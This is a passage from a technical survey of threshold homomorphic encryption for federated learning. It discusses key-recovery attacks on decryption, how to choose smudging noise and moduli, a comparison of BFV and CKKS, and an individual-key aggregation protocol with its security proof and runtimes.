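These numbers are too small to wrap around q, so the coalition can use ordinary least squares. If all errors have a standard deviation of 3.2, the disturbance has a standard deviation of about 470. One round with 2,000 ciphertexts gives 16 million equations in 16,384 unknowns. By a rough calculation, this determines each coefficient of s to within about 0.04. The coefficients are whole numbers, so rounding the estimates gives the key.

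### Key recovery during federated training

Most of these studies attack a library through the abstract game. Bendoukha, Sirdey and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the (in)Security of Threshold FHE-Based Federated Learning*, applied the attacks to federated learning, where clients encrypt successive model updates and a server aggregates them. They found that either the server or a single client could recover the key. The attacks barely affected training progress or the final model's quality, so the other participants would be unlikely to notice.

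An attacker who only listened would not affect training. The small effect suggests that the attackers changed something they sent, for instance to increase the noise in a ciphertext before decryption. If so, the attacks fall outside the semi-honest model. They would still matter to a hospital that has accepted this model because it trusts its partners. A partner whose server has been hacked may stop following the protocol, and the hospital would not be able to tell from the training curve.

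### Threshold schemes that need only some of the clients

Cho, Kim and Lee show in *(In)Security of Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption based on Shamir Secret Sharing* (2024) that large noise does not always hide small noise. They study a 2018 construction by Boneh and others in which any t of N parties can decrypt (t here is the number of parties, not the BFV modulus). To recover the key, the parties multiply their shares by public fractions that depend on who takes part. The construction scales all noise by (N!)² so that multiplying it by these fractions gives whole numbers.

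Suppose that any two of three parties can decrypt, and that parties 1 and 3 do so. The fraction for party 1 is 3/2, and (3!)² is 36. If party 3 is corrupt, it can remove the message and its own noise from the total, and is left with

36·e + (3/2)·36·e_1 = 18·(2e + 3e_1)

where e comes from the ciphertext and e_1 is party 1's smudging noise. Dividing by 18 and taking the remainder modulo 3 eliminates e_1, however large it is. For e = 1 and e_1 = 1,000,000, the quotient is 3,000,002 and the remainder is 2, which means that e is 1, or differs from 1 by a multiple of 3. With more parties the fractions can have larger numerators, which determine a larger e. The attacker then has the ciphertext noise, and linear algebra gives the key.

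Boneh and others had proved this construction secure by simulation. Cho and colleagues traced the error to a step in the proof that omits the fraction in front of the ciphertext noise. Multiplying the ciphertext noise by (N!)⁴ instead repairs the proof. However, they argue that the repaired scheme still fails in practice if the library adds encrypted values by adding the ciphertexts, as OpenFHE, HElib and SEAL do. They recommend refreshing the noise after every addition, for example by bootstrapping, a computationally intensive procedure that replaces a ciphertext with a less noisy one.

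In the protocol where all L clients decrypt, the shares add up without fractions, so the remainder trick does not work and the smudging proof for averaging still holds. That proof may not apply if a federation switches to a t-of-N scheme to cope with absent clients.

### Fixing the computation in advance

IND-CPA-D lets the adversary choose any function that the scheme can evaluate. According to Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, the smudging noise must therefore hide the ciphertext noise for every computation that the parameters allow, which often makes the parameters impractically large. In 2024 Alexandru and others proposed a weaker definition, application-aware IND-CPA-D, in which the designer specifies the permitted computation beforehand and chooses the noise for that computation alone.

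Averaging suits this definition well. The only permitted computation is the sum of L fresh ciphertexts, one from each client, so the designer can bound its noise before training starts. The noise does not depend on the clients' updates, because addition does not multiply noise by a message. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues adopted the definition in both of their papers, assuming that the clients and the aggregator follow their instructions exactly. The definition is sufficient under that assumption, because the simulation proof for the threshold protocol covers exactly this computation.

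More recent work suggests that some such restriction is unavoidable. Checri, Clet and colleagues (2026), in *Impossibility of CPAD security for a class of FHE schemes*, prove that no scheme can satisfy IND-CPA-D if its homomorphic addition is a linear operation on ciphertexts. The result covers the basic versions of BFV, BGV and CKKS, unless bootstrapping follows each addition. They also recovered the key of DE-CKKS, a variant in OpenFHE that estimates the noise dynamically, within hours on an ordinary laptop.

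Security under the application-aware definition depends on somebody enforcing the permitted computation. Suppose the clients choose smudging noise 2⁶⁴ times as wide as the noise of an honest sum. If the aggregator doubles the summed ciphertext 64 times before asking for decryption, the ciphertext's noise becomes as wide as the smudging noise, which no longer hides it. The clients cannot detect this because they receive only c_1, which looks random in either case.

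They could check it by adding up the c_1 parts of all the encrypted updates, provided each client signs its own. In the earlier example with 32 clients, each client would have to download another 7.6 GB per round. A federation that skips this check relies on the aggregator's software to compute the right sum, even though the encryption is supposed to remove the need to trust the aggregator.

### What to check in the code

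A reviewer should first check where the function that computes a decryption share gets its noise. A default width of 0 or 3.2, or a fixed constant from an example file, is a warning sign, because the width should depend on the noise in the summed ciphertext. *HE-OFT* reports smudging noise only eight times as wide as the fresh encryption noise, a value taken from the library's own tests. Averaging 64 decryptions of the same ciphertext would reduce the smudging noise to the width of the encryption noise, and averaging more would reduce it further.

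One passage in Checri and colleagues' paper and one in the Vigo team's 2024 paper describe the smudging variance as independent of λ, although the formulas in both papers make it grow as 2^λ. The Vigo team's 2026 paper states the dependence on λ correctly.

The random number generator also matters. Smudging noise for ten clients can reach about 2⁸⁹, which is too large for a 64-bit integer, so a programmer might generate it as a floating-point number, which stores only 53 significant bits. The smudging noise would then nearly always be a multiple of 2³⁰, and the ciphertext noise, which is below about 2²⁵, would be visible in the remainder after division by 2³⁰. Cho and colleagues found the same kind of leak.

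For BFV, the reviewer should also check how the software estimates the probability of decryption failure. The estimate should not assume that the ciphertexts in a sum are independent unless the code guarantees it. Checri and colleagues recommend refusing to decrypt when the noise exceeds the planned limit. In a single-key system, the failure probability has to be negligible, on the order of 2⁻¹²⁸. With full smudging noise, it can be chosen for reliability alone, and Checri and colleagues use 2⁻⁴⁰ in their threshold examples.

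Finally, the client software should limit what it helps to decrypt. It should answer one request per round and resend its stored share if the connection fails. It should reject a second sum over a different set of clients, because subtracting one sum from the other could reveal a single update. In t-of-N schemes, changing the set of decrypting clients is also a risk, because an attacker can combine shares from different sets to cancel the smudging noise and recover the key shares. *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics* (2026) describes a system that generates new keys in every round for this reason, and reports that the overhead is negligible compared with local training and communication.

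## Choosing the noise, the modulus and the number format

Smudging noise wide enough to prevent these attacks takes up more than half the bits of the modulus q. If 32 clients want their sum to 20 bits of precision, q needs about 119 bits, 69 of them for smudging. The length of q determines the size of every message, so a designer needs to know what each bit is for.

The choices follow this order:

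1. Decide how precise the average must be. This fixes t for BFV, or the largest acceptable error ε for CKKS.
2. Fix L, the largest number of clients that will take part.
3. Calculate a bound on the noise in the decrypted sum.
4. Choose q large enough to hold the message and the noise.
5. Choose a ring degree n large enough to make RLWE hard for that q.

The noise bound in step 3 also depends on n, so the designer starts with a guess for n and repeats steps 3 to 5 if the guess is too small.

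### Precision

In BFV, t has to hold the sum of all the updates. Suppose 32 clients have parameters between −1 and 1 and choose t = 2²⁰. The sum must stay between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹, so each client can multiply its parameters by at most about 16,000 before rounding. The rounding then changes each parameter, and therefore the average, by at most 0.00003. The multiplier of 65,536 in the earlier example would need t = 2²², which would make q two bits longer.

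In CKKS, the designer sets the scale Δ to the noise bound divided by ε. With ε = 2⁻²⁰ and an average between −1 and 1, the error in the average is at most 0.000001. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues measure precision as log₂ t in BFV and log₂(1/ε) in CKKS, so both settings have "20 bits" in their comparisons.

### The noise bound

The noise in one fresh ciphertext is u·e_pk + e_0 + s·e_1. Encryption errors have a standard deviation of 3.2, and libraries usually cut them off at six standard deviations, so no coefficient exceeds B = 19.2.

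Every coefficient of a product of two polynomials is a sum of n terms. The coefficients of u are −1, 0 or 1, and e_pk is the sum of L clients' errors, so u·e_pk is at most n·L·B. The coefficients of s can be as large as L, so s·e_1 has the same limit. With e_0, the noise in one ciphertext is at most B(2nL + 1), and the sum of L ciphertexts has at most

B_ct = L·B·(2nL + 1)

The same bound appears in *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2025). Each client then adds smudging noise of up to 2^(λ/2)·B_ct, which gives a total of

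B_final = (1 + L·2^(λ/2))·B_ct

For L = 32, n = 8,192 and λ = 128, B_ct is about 2^28.3, one client's smudging noise is at most 2^92.3, and B_final is about 2^97.3.

The conditions for correct decryption, solved for q, are

- BFV: q > 2t·B_final + t²
- CKKS: q > 2·B_final·(1/ε + 1), if the average lies between −1 and 1

With 20 bits of precision, both give about 2^118.3, so q needs 119 bits. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues use 120 in their 2026 measurements. The bits add up as follows:

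| Source | Factor | Bits of q |
|---|---|---|
| Largest encryption error, B | 19.2 | 4.3 |
| Encryption under the collective key, 2nL + 1 | 524,289 | 19.0 |
| Adding 32 ciphertexts | 32 | 5.0 |
| Smudging, 2^(λ/2) | 2⁶⁴ | 64.0 |
| Adding 32 clients' smudging noise | 32 | 5.0 |
| Precision, 2t or 2/ε | 2²¹ | 21.0 |
| Total | | 118.3 |

The modulus grows as the cube of the number of clients L, so doubling L adds three bits. It needs 114 bits for ten clients and 124 for a hundred. Each extra bit of precision adds one bit to the modulus.

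The example parameters in the 2024 paper by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues at Vigo are not a good guide. For BFV with 16 clients, n = 16,384 and 45 bits of precision, they list a required modulus of 232 bits, but their formula gives 142 bits.

### The ring degree

The usual tables for 128-bit security allow a modulus of a little over 50 bits at n = 2,048, a little over 100 at n = 4,096 and a little over 210 at n = 8,192. In the example, a guess of n = 4,096 gives a modulus of 118 bits, which is too long, so the designer must use n = 8,192. The modulus q can then grow by about 90 bits before n must double again.

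Without smudging, the noise in the sum would be only B_ct, and a 50-bit modulus would be enough. At n = 2,048 the required modulus would be 48 bits, which that ring degree allows. Smudging therefore quadruples the ring degree.

Estimates of RLWE security change, so a designer whose parameters are close to a limit should recalculate their security. Checri and colleagues ran the lattice estimator, a program that estimates how much computation the best known attacks need, on settings that libraries offered as 128-bit secure. It gave 98 bits for n = 2,048 with a 54-bit modulus and 95 bits for n = 4,096 with a 109-bit modulus.

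Because n must be a power of two, a slightly longer modulus can force n to double, which makes computation much slower. Checri and colleagues measured this in OpenFHE for computations that include multiplications. For five decrypting parties and one multiplication, smudging raised the modulus from 120 to 153 bits, and each multiplication took 28% longer. For three multiplications in a row, the modulus went from 180 to 258 bits, n doubled to 16,384, and each multiplication took 3.2 times as long.

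### Bytes per parameter

With two polynomials for the encrypted update and one for the decryption share, a client uploads 3·log₂ q bits per parameter in every round.

| | Encrypted update | Decryption share | Total upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption, 32-bit numbers | 4 bytes | none | 4 bytes |
| Threshold protocol, 120-bit q | 30 bytes | 15 bytes | 45 bytes |
| Same without smudging (insecure), 50-bit q | 12.5 bytes | 6.3 bytes | 18.8 bytes |

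Encryption makes the upload about eleven times as large, at 45 bytes per parameter, and smudging accounts for 26 of those bytes. The ring degree hardly affects these numbers, since a polynomial with twice as many coefficients also holds twice as many parameters.

The bound B_ct is pessimistic because it assumes that every error takes its largest value and that all the signs agree. By a rough calculation, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 10,700, and six standard deviations are about 2¹⁶, well below 2^28.3. If the designer sets the smudging noise to 2⁶⁴ times this standard deviation and leaves nine standard deviations of room for the total, a modulus of 105 bits is enough. This saves about five bytes per parameter.

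The calculation treats the clients' errors as independent, which is true in an averaging round as long as the aggregator adds each client's fresh ciphertext exactly once.

Checri and colleagues also start from the standard deviation σ_ct of the ciphertext noise. For K decrypting parties and a decryption failure probability p, they require

q ≥ 2t·σ_ct·√(1 + K·2^λ) / √p

With the numbers above and p = 2⁻⁴⁰, this gives a 121-bit modulus. It is no shorter than the worst-case modulus because the derivation uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and so requires a margin of about a million standard deviations. For Gaussian noise, a margin of about seven gives the same probability.

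### Why 2⁶⁴ can give 128-bit security

The published rule makes the variance of the smudging noise 2^λ times that of the ciphertext noise, so at λ = 128 the smudging noise is only 2⁶⁴ times as wide. As the security proof showed, this leaves a statistical distance of about 2⁻⁶⁴ per coefficient, so a claim of 128-bit security needs a further argument.

That argument comes from work on CKKS. Li and Micciancio discovered the attack on CKKS decryption, and in 2022 they and two colleagues worked out how much noise prevents it. Their paper, *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy*, treats decryption as the release of a statistic about secret data. Differential privacy adds enough noise to such a release that the result hardly depends on the secret, which here is the ciphertext noise.

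They measure what remains visible with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. For two Gaussians of standard deviation σ whose centres are e apart, it is

D = e² / (2σ²)

If σ is 2⁶⁴ times the typical size of e, then the divergence D is about 2⁻¹²⁹, because it depends on the square of e/σ. The statistical distance depends on e/σ itself.

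The square of the attacker's edge is the right measure if the attacker has to repeat an experiment to gain confidence. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.51, it takes about 10,000 tosses, or 1/0.01², to be reasonably sure that it is biased. An attacker whose guess has an edge of 2⁻⁶⁴ over chance likewise needs about 2¹²⁸ samples. Li and colleagues therefore use a definition of bit security that squares the attacker's edge. Under that definition, a system with κ bits of security under ideal noise keeps at least κ − 8 bits under real noise if the divergence of the real noise from the ideal is at most 2^(1−κ).

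They also prove that substantially narrower noise allows an attack on CKKS in the IND-CPA-D game. Another of their attacks works when the software adjusts the noise to the error it finds in a particular ciphertext, because the noise width then depends on secret information. A federation should therefore calculate the width from public parameters before training and keep it fixed.

**Dependence on λ.** The width must grow with λ, although both 2024 papers contain a sentence to the contrary. Checri and colleagues demonstrated this by attacking Lattigo's constant width of 2³⁰. With a 101-bit modulus and t = 65,537, smudging noise of that width has a probability below 3.1 × 10⁻³³ of changing the decoded value of a coefficient that has no ciphertext noise, so the attacker can reliably recognise such a coefficient. The width can be independent of λ only in protocols that cancel the ciphertext noise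 before anyone sees the result, such as the individual-key protocol from Vigo.

### The loss over a whole training run

An update of 16,384,000 parameters, decrypted in each of 1,000 rounds, gives the coalition about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ noisy coefficients, or 2^33.9. Li and colleagues prove that the attacker's advantage, in the squared sense, is at most half the sum of the divergences. With a divergence of 2⁻¹²⁹ per coefficient, this bound is about 2⁻⁹⁶. The published rule therefore provides about 96 bits of statistical security for the whole run, although λ is 128.

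Pinsker's inequality bounds the statistical distance by √(D/2), which is 2⁻⁴⁸ here. The earlier calculation for uniform noise added up the distances of all the coefficients and reached only 2⁻³¹. Gaussian noise does better because the divergences of the coefficients add up, so the bound on the distance grows only with the square root of their number. Uniform noise doesn't have this advantage because its divergence is infinite, since a single value outside the range that both distributions share reveals the shift. Gaussian noise is therefore the better choice when the designer can use either.

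Li and colleagues argue that the statistical part can be smaller than 128 bits. They suggest 128 bits for the computational part and 64 for the statistical part, or 80 or 100 for more caution. Cryptographers choose 128 bits for RLWE because faster computers and better algorithms may weaken it, but a statistical bound already holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. For CKKS, using 64 statistical bits instead of 128 reduces the added noise from about 75 bits to about 45.

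Applied to the averaging example, with 32 clients, 20 bits of precision and 1,000 rounds, their bound gives these options:

| Statistical security for the whole run | Attacker's edge at most | Smudging factor | Length of q | Upload per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 2⁸⁰ | 135 bits | 51 bytes |
| 96 bits (published rule) | 2⁻⁴⁸ | 2⁶⁴ | 119 bits | 45 bytes |
| 64 bits | 2⁻³² | 2⁴⁸ | 103 bits | 39 bytes |

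An attacker who has recorded every round and has unlimited computing power gets an edge of 2⁻³², or about one in four billion. The published factor is a reasonable default, with a wide margin for a run of this length. If the clients keep their keys for longer, each fourfold increase in the number of decrypted coefficients requires one more bit of smudging noise.

The smallest option might also allow n = 4,096, which would need a 102-bit modulus. That is just within the limit in the usual tables, but Checri and colleagues estimated only 106 bits of security for an almost identical setting with a 101-bit modulus.

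### BFV or CKKS

CKKS does not round the noise away, so all the smudging noise ends up in the decrypted average. Checri and colleagues concluded that this makes CKKS much less attractive for threshold decryption. They wrote that noise with a standard deviation on the order of 2^(λ/2) would make the results unusable for 64-bit data.

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues replied in 2024 that the designer can also make the scale larger. In the example, the noise reaches 2^97.3, and a scale of 2^117.3 keeps the error below 2⁻²⁰. The doubt is justified if a federation adds the smudging noise but keeps the scale of an ordinary CKKS application, perhaps 2⁴⁰. With a suitable scale, CKKS needs the same 119 bits as BFV, because BFV also needs room for the noise below its message.

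The two conditions on q show when one format needs a shorter modulus than the other. CKKS does if

t² / (2·B_final) + t − 1 > 1/ε

Which term on the left dominates depends on the size of t:

- If t is well below 2·B_final, the term t dominates. BFV and CKKS need practically the same modulus for the same number of bits.
- If t is well above 2·B_final, the squared term dominates. Each extra bit of precision then adds two bits to the BFV modulus and only one to the CKKS modulus.

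With full smudging and 32 clients, CKKS needs a smaller modulus than BFV only when the precision exceeds about 98 bits. At 110 bits, for instance, BFV would need a modulus of about 220 bits and CKKS about 208. Model parameters are usually 32-bit floating-point numbers with 24 significant bits, so a federation that uses the threshold protocol will never reach 98 bits of precision.

The change comes much earlier if the final noise is small. In the Vigo team's individual-key protocol, the noise is at most L·B, or 614 for 32 clients, and the two formats diverge at about 10 bits. With a 42-bit modulus, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues get 21 bits of precision from BFV and 30 from CKKS. With a 92-bit modulus, they get 46 and 80.

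This advantage of CKKS depends on how BFV decodes. BFV sets Δ to q/t rounded down. The rounding error, multiplied by a message as large as t/2, acts as additional noise and produces the t² term in the condition on q. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues note that this term arises when t does not divide q and the decoder multiplies by t/q. If the decoder divides by Δ instead, BFV and CKKS behave almost alike at every precision. An averaging protocol can safely divide by Δ because t is large enough to hold the whole sum.

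BFV and CKKS can still have different errors at the same bit count. With 32 clients and 20 bits, the bound on the error in the average was 0.00003 for BFV and 0.000001 for CKKS, because the BFV clients must reserve five bits of t to make room for the sum. To guarantee the smaller error, BFV would need t = 2²⁵ and a 124-bit modulus. However, the rounding errors of 32 clients mostly cancel, and the typical BFV error is about 0.000003, so the difference would matter in few applications.

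For the threshold protocol, the choice between BFV and CKKS therefore depends on the software. A CKKS client must multiply floating-point parameters by a 118-bit scale, which does not fit in a 64-bit machine word. BFV can encode with ordinary modular arithmetic, which is one reason it was faster in the measurements above. CKKS makes more sense in protocols with little final noise, or if the designer wants to use the error to protect the published average, which requires a separate proof.

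### Methods that need less noise

Recent research offers several ways around wide smudging noise, but each has a price for a federation that averages updates.

**Rényi divergence.** Some proofs measure closeness with the Rényi divergence, which compares two distributions through powers of the ratio of their probabilities. If the divergence is small, an event that is very unlikely under one distribution is also unlikely under the other. When a Gaussian with standard deviation σ is shifted by e in each of N coefficients, the divergence stays bounded if σ is about √N times e. In the example, √N is 128,000, or about 2¹⁷, so the smudging factor would drop from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁷ and the modulus from 119 to 72 bits.

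This argument can show that a coalition has almost no chance of computing the secret key. Input privacy requires that the coalition cannot tell a real view from a simulated one, which the argument does not show. With noise this narrow, an attacker with unlimited computing power could often tell them apart. Boudgoust and Scholl, who built a threshold scheme on the Rényi divergence in 2023, had to add a conversion step to obtain the stronger kind of security.

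Their definition also excludes an attacker who sees decryption shares of a ciphertext whose content is supposed to stay secret, according to Cini, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Tulva*. This can happen in a federation if the connection fails after one of two honest clients has sent its share. The coalition then holds part of the decryption of a sum that it never sees.

**Wide noise in a separate layer.** Cini and colleagues cover this attacker, but their proof still requires masking noise that grows faster than any polynomial in the security parameter. They leave smaller noise to future work. In Tulva, anyone can convert a ciphertext into one under a second key, and only that key is split among the parties. This keeps the parameters of the threshold step almost independent of the homomorphic scheme.

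A decryption share in Tulva takes 6 to 25 bits per bit of plaintext. The averaging protocol already uses only 6 (120 bits for a 20-bit value), so Tulva would not save bandwidth in a federation where every client helps to decrypt. Tulva also relies on a trusted dealer to generate the keys, and it does not support CKKS directly because it needs exact decryption.

**Rounding before anyone sees the result.** Zyskind and others avoid wide noise in a 2025 scheme in which all parties decrypt together, as in the averaging protocol. The parties run an interactive protocol that rounds the shared decryption while it is still secret, which removes the ciphertext noise before the result becomes public. According to Cini and colleagues, all parties have to interact both in a preparation phase and during decryption. Hospitals with reliable connections could do that, but they would have to process each of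 the millions of parameters this way in every round.

**Encrypting the decryption shares.** If only some of the clients need to decrypt, the factors that recombine their shares also multiply the smudging noise and can make it too large for correct decryption. Chang and Li (2025), in *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity*, avoid this by having each party encrypt its share and its smudging noise separately. The aggregator multiplies only the encrypted shares by the factors, then adds the encrypted noise, and the parties decrypt the result together. This keeps the smudging noise from growing but adds a decryption step. The noise must still be wide enough to hide the ciphertext noise. If all L clients decrypt, there are no such factors and the method has no benefit.

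## Encrypting under individual keys and cancelling the noise

The threshold protocol needs wide smudging noise because its clients can hide the ciphertext noise but cannot remove it. That noise, u·e_pk + e_0 + s·e_1, depends on the error in the collective public key and on the collective secret key, and nobody knows either. In September 2026, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues proposed a protocol without a collective public key. Each client encrypts under its own secret key, so the only noise in its ciphertext is a small polynomial that it sampled itself. The client stores this polynomial and subtracts it during decryption.

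The clients can jointly decrypt the sum of ciphertexts under different keys only if all the ciphertexts use the same random polynomial a. But sharing a leaks information. To prevent this, each client adds a random polynomial to its key, chosen so that these polynomials sum to zero.

### Setting up shares of zero

Before training starts, the L clients run a short protocol among themselves:

1. Client i draws a uniformly random polynomial for every other client, and computes one for itself so that all L polynomials add up to zero.
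2. It sends each of the others its polynomial over a private channel.
3. It adds the polynomials it has received to the one it kept. The result is its share, r_i.

Each polynomial ends up in exactly one client's share, so r_1 + r_2 + … + r_L = 0. With integers modulo 1,000 and three clients, a run could look like this:

| Drawn by | For client 1 | For client 2 | For client 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
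| Client 1 | −190 | 310 | −120 | 0 |
| Client 2 | 240 | −420 | 180 | 0 |
| Client 3 | 150 | −340 | 190 | 0 |
| Share r_i | 200 | −450 | 250 | 0 |

If client 2 is corrupt, the coalition knows the numbers in client 2's row and column, so it can work out that r_1 + r_3 = 450. It does not know the −120 that client 1 sent to client 3 or the 150 that client 3 sent back, so r_1 could still be anything.

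Clients could mask their updates directly with shares of zero, without encryption, but they would need new shares in every round, each as long as the update. With 32 clients and 16,384,000 parameters, each client would have to send about 2 GB of shares per round or expand a short seed for every other client. In the protocol of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, the client multiplies the same short r_i by a new a each time, so a single setup can serve the whole training run.

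### One aggregation round

Each client also independently draws a key s_i with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. The clients compute a by feeding a shared seed and a counter into a pseudorandom function, so nobody has to send it.

Client i draws a small noise polynomial e_i and sends the aggregator

b_i = −a·(s_i + r_i) + e_i + Δm_i

This is the first half of an ordinary secret-key ciphertext under the key s_i + r_i. The second half would be a, which the clients already have. The aggregator adds up what it receives, and the shares of zero cancel:

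b = b_1 + … + b_L = −a·s + e + Δm

Here s, e and m are the sums of the clients' keys, noises and messages. To decrypt, client i draws fresh noise ẽ_i from the same narrow distribution as e_i and releases the decryption share

h_i = a·s_i − e_i + ẽ_i

The shares add up to a·s − e + ẽ, where ẽ is the sum of the fresh noises. Adding them to b gives

d = (−a·s + e + Δm) + (a·s − e + ẽ) = Δm + ẽ

The ciphertext noise has gone. What remains is at most L·B, a few hundred for 32 clients, where the threshold protocol leaves about 2⁹⁷.

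The example below uses the same inputs, keys, q = 1,000 and Δ = 50 as before, with a = 371:

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input m_i (secret) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Key s_i (secret) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of zero r_i (secret) | 200 | −450 | 250 | 0 |
| Encryption noise e_i (secret) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Ciphertext b_i | 580 | 571 | 78 | 229 |
| Fresh noise ẽ_i (secret) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
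| Decryption share h_i | 372 | −372 | 373 | 373 |

Client 1, for instance, computes −371·201 + 1 + 150 = −74,420, which is 580 modulo 1,000. The total is 229 + 373 = 602, and 602 × 20/1,000 = 12.04, which decodes to 12. The encryption noises happen to sum to zero here, but they would cancel anyway because each client subtracts its own.

For a weighted average, the clients can apply the weights before encrypting, as in the threshold protocol. If the aggregator instead multiplies the ciphertexts by whole-number weights α_i, client i releases α_i·(a·s_i − e_i) + ẽ_i. The setup must then produce shares with α_1·r_1 + … + α_L·r_L = 0. To get these, each client divides its share by α_i modulo q, which requires every weight to have an inverse modulo q. The weights do not amplify the noise, because the α_i·e_i terms cancel too.

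A decryption share does not depend on the sum, so a client can compute its share while encrypting. The client then stores h_i and deletes e_i.

### Why each key needs a share of zero

In the threshold protocol, a client's decryption share cannot decrypt its own ciphertext, because the share is computed for the sum, which has a different second part. Here every ciphertext has the same a, so the share can decrypt it. If client 1 encrypted under s_1 alone, it would send −371 + 1 + 150 = −220 and later the share 372. The aggregator would add the two, get 152 and decode client 1's input, 3.

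With r_1 in the key, adding the two messages gives

b_1 + h_1 = Δm_1 − a·r_1 + ẽ_1

In the example this is 580 + 372 = 952, which decodes to 19. The key s_1 and the noise e_1 have cancelled, but r_1 still hides the input. A coalition of client 2 and the aggregator knows that r_1 + r_3 = 450. If the shares r_1 and r_3 were 300 and 150 instead of 200 and 250, and the honest inputs were 5 and 2 instead of 3 and 4, clients 1 and 3 would have sent the same four messages, so the coalition learns only that the honest inputs add up to 7.

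The hiding is perfect in this example because the clients use their shares only once. In real training, client 1 uses the same r_1 for thousands of ciphertexts, each with a different a, and RLWE protects its update, with r_1 as the secret and ẽ_1 as the noise. The fresh noise can be small, but without it, a coalition that knew one block of client 1's update could solve linear equations for r_1 and read all the other blocks.

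Other individual-key schemes have had this leak. In *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that an adversary can use partial decryptions to infer individual clients' plaintexts in CDKS, a widely cited family of multi-key versions of BFV and CKKS. They fix this by adding to each ciphertext an encrypted random mask that disappears in the joint decryption. With CKKS, the fix less than doubles the running time and traffic of federated learning. CDKS also supports multiplication and lets clients join without a common setup, so its masks are harder to construct than shares of zero.

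The formula for b_1 + h_1 also shows that the key s_i keeps the sum unreadable until the clients release their shares, but does not help hide one client's update from a coalition that has both messages. If the aggregator is not supposed to learn the average, the clients can send their decryption shares to one client over the private channels they set up earlier. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues allow any client to take this role.

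If the aggregator is allowed to see every average, the protocol could omit s_i. Each client would send the single polynomial −a·r_i + Δm_i + ẽ_i, and the aggregator would only add these polynomials and decode the sum. Each polynomial reveals no more than the two messages it replaces, since anyone could compute it from them, and sending it instead halves the upload.

### The proof

The simulator again computes one honest client's decryption share backwards from the known average. In the threshold protocol, the result was off by the ciphertext noise. Here the real shares satisfy

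h_1 + … + h_L = Δm + ẽ − b

The ciphertext noise does not appear on the right-hand side. The simulator can draw the honest clients' fresh noise itself, so the share it computes backwards needs no wide noise.

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues prove input privacy against a static semi-honest coalition of the aggregator and up to L − 1 clients, assuming that RLWE is hard. Let ε be the best advantage in telling an RLWE sample from random, L_H the number of honest clients, and N_ctx the number of ciphertexts per update. Their proof changes the real view into the simulated one in three steps:

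1. One honest client, h, encrypts the sum of all the honest updates, and the other honest clients encrypt zeros. The average stays the same. This costs 2ε for each of the L_H·N_ctx honest ciphertexts.
2. Client h also encrypts zeros, at a cost of 2ε for each of its N_ctx ciphertexts. The other honest clients' decryption shares become uniformly random, at 3ε each, and the simulator computes h's share backwards.
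3. All the honest ciphertexts become uniformly random, at ε each.

The total is

(2L_H + 2 + 3(L_H − 1) + L_H)·N_ctx·ε = (6L_H − 1)·N_ctx·ε

A decryption share adds 3ε to the security loss because it contains the same s_i and e_i as the client's ciphertext, so the proof cannot replace it on its own. The proof uses the share together with α_i·b_i + h_i, in which s_i and e_i cancel, and applies the RLWE assumption three times, for the secrets s_i, r_i and s_i + r_i.

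With 32 honest clients and 8,000 ciphertexts each, the factor in front of ε is about 1.5 million, or 2^20.5. If ε is 2⁻¹²⁸, the coalition's advantage is at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁷ for one round and 2⁻⁹⁷ for 1,000 rounds. Unlike the threshold protocol's bound, this one has no second, statistical term to keep small.

The published argument is incomplete in two places. Its first step applies RLWE to the ciphertexts alone, but the coalition also has decryption shares that contain the same noise. This gap closes if the proof first uses RLWE with secret s_i to make the decryption shares look random, which leaves the polynomials −a·r_i + Δm_i + ẽ_i as the only messages that depend on the updates.

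The second gap concerns the noise ẽ_i in these polynomials. After decryption, the coalition knows both Δm + ẽ and m, so it can compute ẽ and subtract its own members' noise to get the sum of the honest clients' fresh noises. The proof, however, replaces each honest client's polynomial as if the coalition knew nothing about its noise.

Other aggregation protocols deal with this leak openly:

- *OPA* (2024), in which each client sends its messages only once per round, relies on an assumption called Hint-LWE, under which noisy products still look random to an adversary who has some extra information about the secret and the noise.
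- Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2026), in *TAPAS*, a protocol with two servers, also assume Hint-LWE in their main theorem.
- The security proof in *Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation via Code-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) explicitly includes the sum of the clients' errors in what the server sees.

The Vigo protocol appears to lose little security. With two honest clients and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3.2, someone who knows the sum of the two noises still faces a standard deviation of 3.2/√2, or about 2.3, in each one. By a rough calculation, this weakens RLWE about as much as lengthening the modulus by half a bit, and the effect on each client's noise is smaller with more honest clients. The smallest parameters tested use a 42-bit modulus where the usual tables allow more than 50 bits, which leaves room for this loss. A rigorous proof should still state the stronger assumption.

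### Running time

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues measured the new protocol under the same conditions as the threshold protocol, with 32 clients, 16,384,000 random parameters per update and a single processor thread. They tried four parameter sets:

| Scheme and precision | n | Length of q | Setup, once (client) | Encryption (client) | Addition (aggregator) | Joint decryption (client) | Total per round |
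|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFV, 21 bits | 2,048 | 42 bits | 14 ms | 2.56 s | 1.42 s | 2.13 s | 6.12 s |
| CKKS, 30 bits | 2,048 | 42 bits | 15 ms | 2.53 s | 1.43 s | 2.34 s | 6.35 s |
| BFV, 46 bits | 4,096 | 92 bits | 36 ms | 2.53 s | 1.37 s | 2.06 s | 5.97 s |
| CKKS, 80 bits | 4,096 | 92 bits | 41 ms | 2.47 s | 1.38 s | 13.15 s | 16.97 s |

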